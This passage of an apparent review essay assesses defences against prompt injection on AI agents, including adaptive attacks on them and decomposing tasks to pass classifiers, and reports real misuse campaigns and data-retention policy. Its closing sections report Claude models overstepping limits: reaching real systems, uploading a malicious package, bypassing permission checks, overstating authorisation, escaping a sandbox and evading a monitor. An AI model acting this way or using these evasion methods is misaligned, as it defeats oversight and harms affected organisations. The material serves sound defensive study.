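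This is a good reason to expect run detectors to be harder to evade, but there is evidence that reading actions is not enough to prevent evasion. MELON, the closest of the twelve to a run detector, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the outside material, not the user. Against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of MELON and in 95% with full knowledge. Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack had also evaded a detector that read only actions.

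Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already tested eight defences for tool-using agents. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each defence. The problem therefore extends beyond chatbots and filters that don't monitor an agent's actions.

None of these experiments measures how often attacks succeed against classifiers of complete runs, such as AgentDoG or TACIT. However, Abbasi and colleagues' test with an altered cue suggests that some run detectors are fragile.

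### What more attempts add

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much more often attacks on an agent succeed when the attacker can retry. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds, reading each response and changing its approach. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeed in 0% to 1% of cases when only the first round counts, and in 8.3% to 19.0% when all 15 rounds count.

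Repeated attempts alone could explain much of that rise. Without any adaptation, an attack with a 1% chance of success per round has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent rounds. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition, the researchers would have to compare their attacker with one that makes 15 attempts and ignores the responses.

The benchmark also shows that an average success rate can hide a particular weakness, which an attacker who can choose the task will exploit. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded at similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The samples are small, and the true rate for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%, but even the low end is above 30%, the top of the range for the other two models.

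The attacker has an advantage because the defenders don't remember earlier attempts. A detector that kept a record of each account could use up to 14 failed attempts as evidence before the successful one, provided the attacker kept using the same account.

### Three defences that report resistance

Three newer defences did much better against adaptive attackers in their developers' own tests. All three work on tool calls, not on text alone.

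*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) borrows the idea of traps from network security. It adds three fake tools to the agent's list, with names so plainly malicious that no legitimate task should need them, and plants five fake credentials, such as passwords. It also checks the values in each call against a list of approved ones, such as known bank accounts. Any call that uses a fake tool or credential, or contains an unapproved value, raises an alarm. There were no false alarms in 485 harmless runs with GPT-4o-mini, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.8%.

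For the adaptive test, the researchers wrote 48 attacks covering three levels of attacker knowledge: that some defence exists, what the fake tools are called, and how all three layers work. They ran each attack three times in each of three languages on each of four models, for a total of 1,728 runs.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 0 |
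| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

The evidence that AgentShield resists evasion on commercial models comes from 43 successful attacks against one small model, none of which it missed. Rassul and Rashid describe the result as 1,728 attempts with no evasion on commercial models, but only half of those runs used commercial models, and GPT-5-mini never carried out an attack, so its runs gave AgentShield nothing to detect. With no misses in 43 attacks, the true miss rate could still be about 8%, or higher if repeats of the same attack tend to have the same outcome.

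The adaptive attacks also may not have been any harder to detect than ordinary ones. In the main test, which used attacks not tailored to the defence, AgentShield missed 12 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attacks did worse, even though an attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't. This suggests that the handwritten attacks made poor use of that knowledge. The researchers used no automated search, which they leave to later work.

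The main acknowledged gap is that an attack using only real tools, approved recipients and permitted values triggers none of the layers. In the invoice run, the payment would set off an alarm only if the list of approved accounts were separate from the supplier's record. If the list comes from that record, the agent has already approved the forger's account at step 4.

**ShadowMem.** Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, built a prompted monitor with a notebook and then trained it. Before each tool call, a small language model updates a short summary of whatever matters for safety, and the same model, in a second role, judges the call from that summary:

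mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁), then dₜ = J(aₜ | mₜ)

Here mₜ is the summary at step t, sₜ₋₁ is the previous step, aₜ is the proposed action and dₜ is the decision to approve or reject it. A summary is useful if it leads to correct decisions later as well as now, so training rewards it for both:

R(mₜ) = Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × (1 if decision k is correct, otherwise 0)

The sum covers every step from t to the end of the run. With γ = 0.25, the current decision counts fully, the next one a quarter as much and the one after that a sixteenth. This encourages the model to keep details such as a second account number, which matters only when the agent makes a payment.

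In the attacks, users led an agent built on GPT-5.1 through a chain of tool calls that each looked harmless. In the first adaptive test, the attacker knew ShadowMem's design, instructions and decision criteria, and could tell whether each action went through. A language model wrote and revised the attacks, which aimed to mislead the summary, the judge or both.

| Version | Ordinary attacks | Aimed at the summary | Aimed at the judge | Aimed at both |
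|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and judge, untrained | 0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Judge alone, trained | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Summary and judge, trained | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

The untrained version of ShadowMem blocked every harmless task, so its 0% attack success rate is worthless as a safety result. It also let attacks through once they were written to persuade it. After training, ShadowMem let 94.4% of harmless tasks finish and still resisted most of the adaptive attacks.

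Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the judge's reasons and the summary itself. The original attacking model did no better than before, at 12.5%. A much stronger one, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, reached 16.7% when it could read the judge's reasons and 25.0% when it could also read the summary. In the successful attack that Wang and colleagues describe, the user gave innocent explanations that nothing in the run could confirm or contradict, and a human reviewer with the same record might well have believed them too.

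The percentages all match whole numbers of successes out of 24 attacks, so 8.3% is two successes and 25.0% is six. Six out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 45%. The trend is plausible, but the study is too small to estimate the rate precisely for any one attacker.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests what caused an agent to propose a call. Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to pay at once. AttriGuard repeats the agent's decision with a rewritten invoice that keeps the facts but weakens anything that reads as a command. If the agent no longer proposes the payment, the planted instruction probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks the call. The repeat keeps the agent's earlier actions the same, so they can't explain a difference. Because agents often vary small details, a language model then decides whether the two calls are equivalent.

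AttriGuard resembles MELON, but it keeps the user's request and weakens the outside material, whereas MELON removes the request. No fixed attack in AgentDojo got past AttriGuard.

He et al. adapted the automated search that Nasr et al. used. Their attacker knew the user's task and the whole defence, and after each attempt it saw which calls AttriGuard had blocked and AttriGuard's intermediate signals. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, and 500 in a second test on Gemini 2.5.

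| Agent's model | Defence | Fixed attacks | 200 adaptive attempts | 500 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | PIGuard | 0% | 55.7% | – |
| Llama 3.3 | PromptArmor | 0% | 41.0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 | MetaSecAlign | 1.6% | 24.6% | – |
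| Llama 3.3 | AttriGuard | 0% | 9.8% | – |

PromptArmor asks a general language model to remove injected instructions from outside material. The AttriGuard test is the strongest evidence of the three, because the same search seriously weakened the other defences. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard, four on Gemini and six on Llama, aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Such a visit can look like part of the user's task, so the agent may still propose it after AttriGuard has weakened the outside text.

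But the search was probably weaker than Nasr and colleagues' original. It succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 24.6% of cases, while theirs reached 96%, also on AgentDojo. The budgets and cases differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a better attacker could succeed more often against AttriGuard too. The extra 300 attempts did not raise the success rate on Gemini, so such an attacker would probably need a different method, not just more attempts. He and colleagues did not use human testers, who had succeeded in every case in the earlier study.

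They also ran AttriGuard at a stricter setting than in their main tests and excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 cases, in which the attacker's goal needs no tool call or the user has left the decision to outside material. A clerk who asks an agent to pay whatever the invoice says comes close to leaving the decision to outside material. If the invoice gives a forged account number and no instructions, the agent would make the same payment in the repeat, and AttriGuard would let it through.

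| Defence | Who wrote the attacks | Attacker's knowledge | Budget | Successful attacks the defence missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentShield | Its developers, by hand | From general to full | 48 attacks, repeated without revision | 0 of 43 on commercial models, 7 of 41 on open ones |
| ShadowMem | Its developers, with language models | Design and instructions, later its internal messages | Repeated revision | 3 to 6 of 24 attempts in the hardest tests |
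| AttriGuard | Its developers, with an adapted search | Full, with live feedback | 200 or 500 attempts per case | 4 and 6 of 61 cases |

Developers designed the attacks in every row, which is a weakness but not a reason to dismiss the results. Nasr and colleagues think a defence's developers are often in the best position to find its flaws, and advise them to look for flaws by hand. They also want developers to make it easy for others to look, since a team that believes in its design may stop too soon.

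### A detector that failed before anyone targeted it

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, are unusually frank about an attack that beat their own detector. Like the system-call detectors of the 1990s, theirs learns only from normal examples. It converts a language model's activations into 16,384 features, of which only a small share are active at once, and sorts about 200,000 safe responses into groups with similar features. A new response gets the score

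s(x) = Σⱼ mⱼ × |zⱼ − μⱼ|

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j, μⱼ is its average in the nearest group, and mⱼ is 1 for the features that are most often active and 0 for the rest. A high score means that the response is unlike the safe ones.

On Llama 3 8B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.937 without training on any unsafe examples. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 46% of unsafe responses. The researchers then tested the detector against an attacker with full access to the language model. The attacker's jailbreak succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama and 47 of 50 to a smaller Qwen model, and the detector flagged none of them.

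That attacker tried only to get the model to comply, not to lower the detector's score. The detector therefore missed an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak that wasn't designed to evade it, which is worse than being evaded. Chen and colleagues expect an attacker who did target the score to be at least as strong, and they don't claim the detector is robust against one. They also explain that a detector with a high AUROC can still fail completely, because an attacker needs only one example that scores below the threshold. The test covered single chat responses, so it is weak evidence about agents' runs, but the point about AUROC applies to any detector with a fixed threshold.

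### Retraining, combining detectors and limiting feedback

Developers can train a defence on each attack that succeeds. This helps against similar attacks, but Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign were all trained on adversarial examples, and new attacks still defeated them almost completely. Nasr and colleagues point to image recognition, where training gave lasting resistance only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and only to the kinds of attack used. ShadowMem's improvement shows that training can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a defence unbeatable.

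Retraining a text filter to be stricter reduces how much ordinary work the agent completes. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5, the agent completed 57.6% of tasks with no defence and no attack, but only 34.8% with PIGuard. PIGuard was also the hardest to beat of the four stand-alone detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, so some of its resistance may come from flagging more text.

Combining detectors can help less against an adaptive attacker than their individual error rates suggest. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If each flags 5% of harmless runs, the pair flags nearly 10%, which may be acceptable. But an adaptive attacker searches for an attack that passes both detectors, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through several detectors combined.

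Using different kinds of evidence should make that search harder. A second filter that reads the same invoice adds little if the forger can reword the text to satisfy both, but checking the account number adds a separate obstacle. AgentShield's layers complemented one another in this way. The list of approved values produced most of the alarms on GPT-4o-mini, while the fake tools contributed far more on GPT-5-mini. Attackers also benefit from variety. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

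A company can also limit what attackers learn by hiding scores and reasons, delaying its response or restricting the number of attempts. ShadowMem's results suggest that hiding the detector's reasoning matters most against skilled attackers, since only the stronger attacking model gained from reading it. A limit on attempts would have to be strict. On Gemini 2.5, half of the successful attacks on PIGuard needed fewer than five attempts, and half of those on MELON needed no more than about ten. These medians exclude failed attacks, so they don't measure how hard a defence is to beat overall.

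Neither measure stops an attacker who can practise elsewhere. They can download an open detector, or buy the same product, and make the first thousand attempts in private. Some participants in the competition also succeeded with little feedback. Limiting feedback is still easy and probably worth doing, because it gives a company time to review accounts with repeated refusals.

### Permission rules outside the model

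With all these responses, an attacker can still influence a model or a score. The alternative is to have ordinary software check each of the agent's tool calls against fixed rules before it runs. If a rule checks whether an account is on a list, for example, the wording of an email can't change the result. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are among the systems that work this way. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and keeps untrusted data from influencing actions. CaMeL plans the agent's actions without reading outside material and tracks which data influenced each call.

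In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL blocked all the fixed attacks, but with Gemini 2.5 the agent completed only 38.0% of tasks, down from 57.6% without a defence. Under attack, an average task took 165 seconds instead of 11. Rassul and Rashid cite a smaller drop in completed tasks, from 84% to 77%, from CaMeL's own evaluation. The size of the drop depends largely on whether the agent can plan its work before reading anything. Strict separation hinders an agent more if it has to follow directions in a document, as some office tasks require.

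He and colleagues did not run their adaptive search against CaMeL, so its 0% isn't comparable with AttriGuard's 6.6%. The lack of adaptive testing extends beyond CaMeL. In June 2026, researchers who compared rule-based systems warned that the systems' developers had validated them on fixed sets of attacks, the same practice that had made the twelve defences look strong. The researchers then extended an adaptive test that Progent's developers had begun, using a small open model on AgentDojo. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test used one attack template and one weak model, so it fell far short of the kind Nasr and colleagues ran.

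Rules can fail too. All seven attacks that AgentShield missed on open models exploited two gaps in its checks on values, not a model's judgement. The researchers consider both gaps easy to fix. They are probably right, since a developer can correct a faulty rule and know exactly what has changed, which is much harder after retraining a classifier. But someone has to foresee what the rule should cover. For the invoice run, a good rule would let the agent pay only accounts that a person has confirmed by another route, and would prevent the agent from editing the list of those accounts.

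Such a rule would stop the €2,400 payment whatever the invoice said and whoever wrote it. It would not stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier twice, or paying €2,500 instead of €2,400, because the money would still go to a confirmed account. A limit on amounts would catch some of these errors, but only the clerk's request and the order show which payment was intended. A detector that reads the run therefore still has to judge the calls that the rules allow.

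## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers know which of their test runs are harmful because they built them, but a company that runs an AI service has to identify harmful use itself and can publish only the cases it has found. Those cases still show what real attackers do with agents and which signs reveal them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds misuse through detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

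### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in its coding agent, Claude Code. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

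The human operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code. The framework split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It kept the overall plan and combined the results across sessions, so the model never received the full context. The operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

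Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, they worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. The operators had to check what Claude reported because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data.

According to Anthropic, the campaign was eventually detected because the attack was sustained. No single request was enough to reveal it. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, which human hackers could not have matched. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) But speed is an unreliable sign of an attack, because legitimate companies also run agents that work faster than people, and an attacker who knows that speed attracts attention can slow down.

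In the ten days after it detected the campaign, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This response came too late for the organisations that the group broke into. The delay between the first intrusion and its detection mattered most to them, but it is unknown because Anthropic gives no date for the start of the campaign. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began to prototype early detection of autonomous attacks.

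Several outside experts doubted Anthropic's report. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders can search for in their own systems. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack.

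Beaumont's point about familiar techniques doesn't count against the account of how Anthropic detected the campaign. Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and the campaign stood out for how the agents used them. The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders can't check who the attackers were, how many victims there were or how much work the agents did.

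Tentler's doubt is weaker, because a single jailbreak template had sharply raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score on AgentHarm. A false story could plausibly have worked on a later model, even if real intrusions are much harder than AgentHarm's tasks. Tentler also spoke of models giving attackers what they want 90% of the time, but Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that agents did. The company doesn't report how often Claude refused.

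### Stolen keys and faster attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists indicators of compromise for several of them, which partly addresses Beaumont's complaint. Anthropic found that the approach it had described in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

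Many of these attackers stole API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI service, instead of using their own accounts. Criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the activity blended in with the real owners' traffic. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

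Stolen keys undermine detectors that rely on a user's history. Brown and colleagues assumed that each user has a stable account, but here one attacker's requests were scattered over several honest customers' accounts, so the problem of unlinkable identities that Sun and colleagues described occurs in practice. A stolen key can also help the defender, because the owner's past use shows what is normal. If a shop's customer-service software suddenly starts probing other companies' networks, the change is suspicious even if each request could come from a security tester.

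Some of the attacks were also too fast for human investigators. In one case, the attackers stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can limit further damage from such an attacker, but only an automatic block during the run could have prevented the theft.

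Anthropic also describes attackers who automated their adaptation to detectors. A group that it associates with Russian state espionage had agents check whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, alter the software until it went undetected. Those products protect computers rather than monitor agents' runs, but attackers could in principle use the same loop against any detector they can test against. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, which supports part of Anthropic's account, but Microsoft's report doesn't confirm what Anthropic says about the role of AI.

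In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to steal an AI vendor's keys for several AI services, by planting instructions in the vendor's automated test environment. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. None of these attempts got access to the model.

Only one of the misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic cites the additional safeguards on these models, which may well have helped. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so attackers could use it for less than a third of the period. Some misuse could also have gone undetected.

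### What banned accounts can and cannot show

Single cases don't show how common misuse is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code. The researchers gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

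These percentages describe the accounts that Anthropic caught and could analyse, not attackers in general. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to study, and an agent's run probably leaves much more detail than a few chat messages, which alone could make agents look over-represented. The study also doesn't give the total number of Claude Code users, so it can't show whether they are more likely than chat users to be attackers. The researchers note that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores.

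The group behind the 2025 campaign had the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of cyberattacks. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more, so a detector that counted suspicious techniques would not have singled the group out. The group differed because its agents chained the techniques together and decided for themselves what to do next. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is now developing signals for this kind of multi-step activity.

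The number of banned accounts also doesn't measure recall, since 832 could be most of the malicious accounts or a small fraction of them. Companies could estimate what they miss from cases they learn about independently of their detectors. For example, Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside investigators. If outsiders reported 50 such operations and the company's monitors had already flagged 40 of them, recall for operations of this kind would be about 80%. Planting known attacks among real runs, as Apollo Research did in its pilot with Anthropic, gives another estimate, but only for the kinds of attack testers think of.

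Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these reports, because describing a dangerous attack that it stopped advertises both the power of its models and the quality of its safeguards. Some details are less flattering, such as a stolen key that attackers used for three weeks, and these are easier to believe because the company gains little by publishing them. Both kinds of detail still need an outside check against the underlying records.

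### Keeping data for 30 days

A detector can connect sessions only if someone has stored them. Many business customers had used Claude with zero data retention, under which the service analyses requests and answers, then discards them. If the careful thief in the invoice example changes the supplier's bank details on Monday and requests the payment on Thursday, a service that has deleted Monday's session can't connect the two requests.

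Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and now keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who tries hundreds of small rewordings of the same request, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

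Under the policy, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

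Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Banks and other regulated firms would have had to tell their own customers that another company held their data, change contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some also handle material that only certain people may read, such as privileged legal documents, confidential financial information and reports on drug safety. They were willing to have suspicious activity reviewed, but only by their own staff.

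Retaining everyone's data to catch a few attackers puts many innocent people at risk. Deleted data can't leak, and no court or agency can demand it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" have become adjacent concepts. Agents make the problem worse because a run can include whole mailboxes and files about people who never agreed to use an AI service. Deletion policies also make exceptions for flagged conversations, which reviewers can read and the company can keep for longer. When misuse is rare, most of these conversations may well be innocent.

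Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for a "meaningful period" but not for 30 days in particular. The published cases offer some support for that length, since the two campaigns with stolen keys lasted about three weeks and a month, but a patient attacker could spread the work over a longer time.

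Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities or the use of stolen credentials. These systems send any alarm directly to the customer, whose staff investigate it, and no human review by Anthropic is required. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

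This design addresses the main objections to Anthropic holding the data, although the data still exist and somebody could steal them or demand them from the customer. The customer now has to pay for the storage and have people to deal with the alarms, which are useless if nobody reads them. A large bank already has such a team, but a smaller firm may not.

Storing data separately could also make some attacks harder to detect. An attacker who uses keys stolen from three companies leaves part of the evidence in each company's cloud. Unless the automated systems compare the three, each company will see only its own part. Sending alarms to the customer also works badly if the person misusing the agent receives them. The length of the rolling window matters too, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed it, according to Help Net Security.

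Eligible organisations can have zero data retention on the Fable models until the new system is ready for them, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page. Classifiers still check their traffic as it happens, but nobody keeps the data needed to connect one session with another later. These customers may be trustworthy, but attackers could still steal their keys, as they did from other trustworthy companies.

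### Classifier figures for cyber and biology

Stored data mainly helps investigators after the event, so developers also run classifiers on live traffic to stop dangerous work as it happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage defence against cyber misuse. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, whose verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks in the training data because these make widespread abuse possible.

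OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cyber or biological topics, and a model trained to reason about safety checks whether a response breaks the rules. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read activations and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

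Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber examples, meaning they flagged essentially all of them. This shows that the classifiers recognise the kinds of misuse Anthropic has collected, but it doesn't measure recall on attacks that look different. A saturated test also can no longer show whether a newer classifier is better.

High recall came with false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets a "safety margin", so the classifiers also block some harmless requests close to the boundary. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 does. Anthropic launched Fable 5 expecting many false positives in biology, because it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic.

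According to Forrester, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber, biology and chemistry safeguards sent requests to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions. If nearly all sessions are harmless, then fewer than about 5% of harmless sessions had a request wrongly rerouted. The rate is probably much higher for people who work in security or biology. These false positives are less disruptive than those from a detector that ends the run, because the user still gets an answer from another model.

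Attacks by outside testers give a better idea of how well the cyber safeguards work. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce known exploits in an isolated test environment. The testers didn't get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in ten sessions they got useful material by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes and small utilities. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. In four of these sessions, a weaker model helped turn the material into a working exploit.

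This is consistent with the nearly perfect recall on Anthropic's test, because the classifiers correctly allowed the individual requests and the harm arose when somebody combined the answers with another model's work. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results by themselves, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. Testing the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would have settled this, but the published results don't include such a test.

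| Measure | Agents or chat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that Trajectory Labs got from Fable 5.1 alone | Multi-step tasks in a sandbox | None |
| Useful answers that an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security company, got from Fable 5.1 | Chat, cyber | 0 of 100 harmful questions, 2 of 100 dual-use ones |
| High-risk requests that GPT-5.6 Sol refused | Chat, biology | 66% |
| Safe requests that GPT-5.6 Sol answered | Chat, biology | 99% |

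The last two figures come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which notes that the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests. A refusal can come from the model's own training or from a system around it, so the 66% isn't the recall of OpenAI's classifier. The figure is also weak evidence about an agent that carries out a long biological task in small steps.

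Anthropic has an internal test that is closer to what an attacker with an agent would do. A language model gets 400 calls to the protected model and has to reach a concrete harmful goal, such as stealing data, in an isolated environment. It gets feedback when the safeguards block it and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. Code checks whether it reached the goal. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. The test is more informative about agents than the share of harmful examples flagged, because it measures whether an attacker who adapts can complete whole tasks.

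### Break-ins without an attacker

Agents have also entered real systems when nobody wanted them to. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published in September 2026, covers these and a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

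Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

Runs like these are difficult for a detector that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, because the testers had asked for hacking. The evidence of a problem was the mismatch between the testers' description and what the tools returned. A detector that reads only requests and tool calls, like Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent, would miss much of that evidence. It would need to know which systems the test was allowed to reach.

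Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found milder examples, in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. An outside testing partner, not Anthropic's monitors, noticed Mythos 5.1 using a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it.

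The internal figure is a rate, unlike the count of banned accounts. The behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which are single outputs of the model. An agent can produce hundreds of completions in a run. At a rate of 0.01%, up to 2% of runs with 200 completions would contain at least one case. The share would be lower if several cases occurred in the same run.

The 0.01% figure also excludes anything the monitor missed. In LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can complete a covert side task without detection, Mythos 5.1 evaded a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Anthropic now uses Opus 4.8 in its main offline monitor. An agent that cuts corners without hiding it is probably easier to catch, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower.
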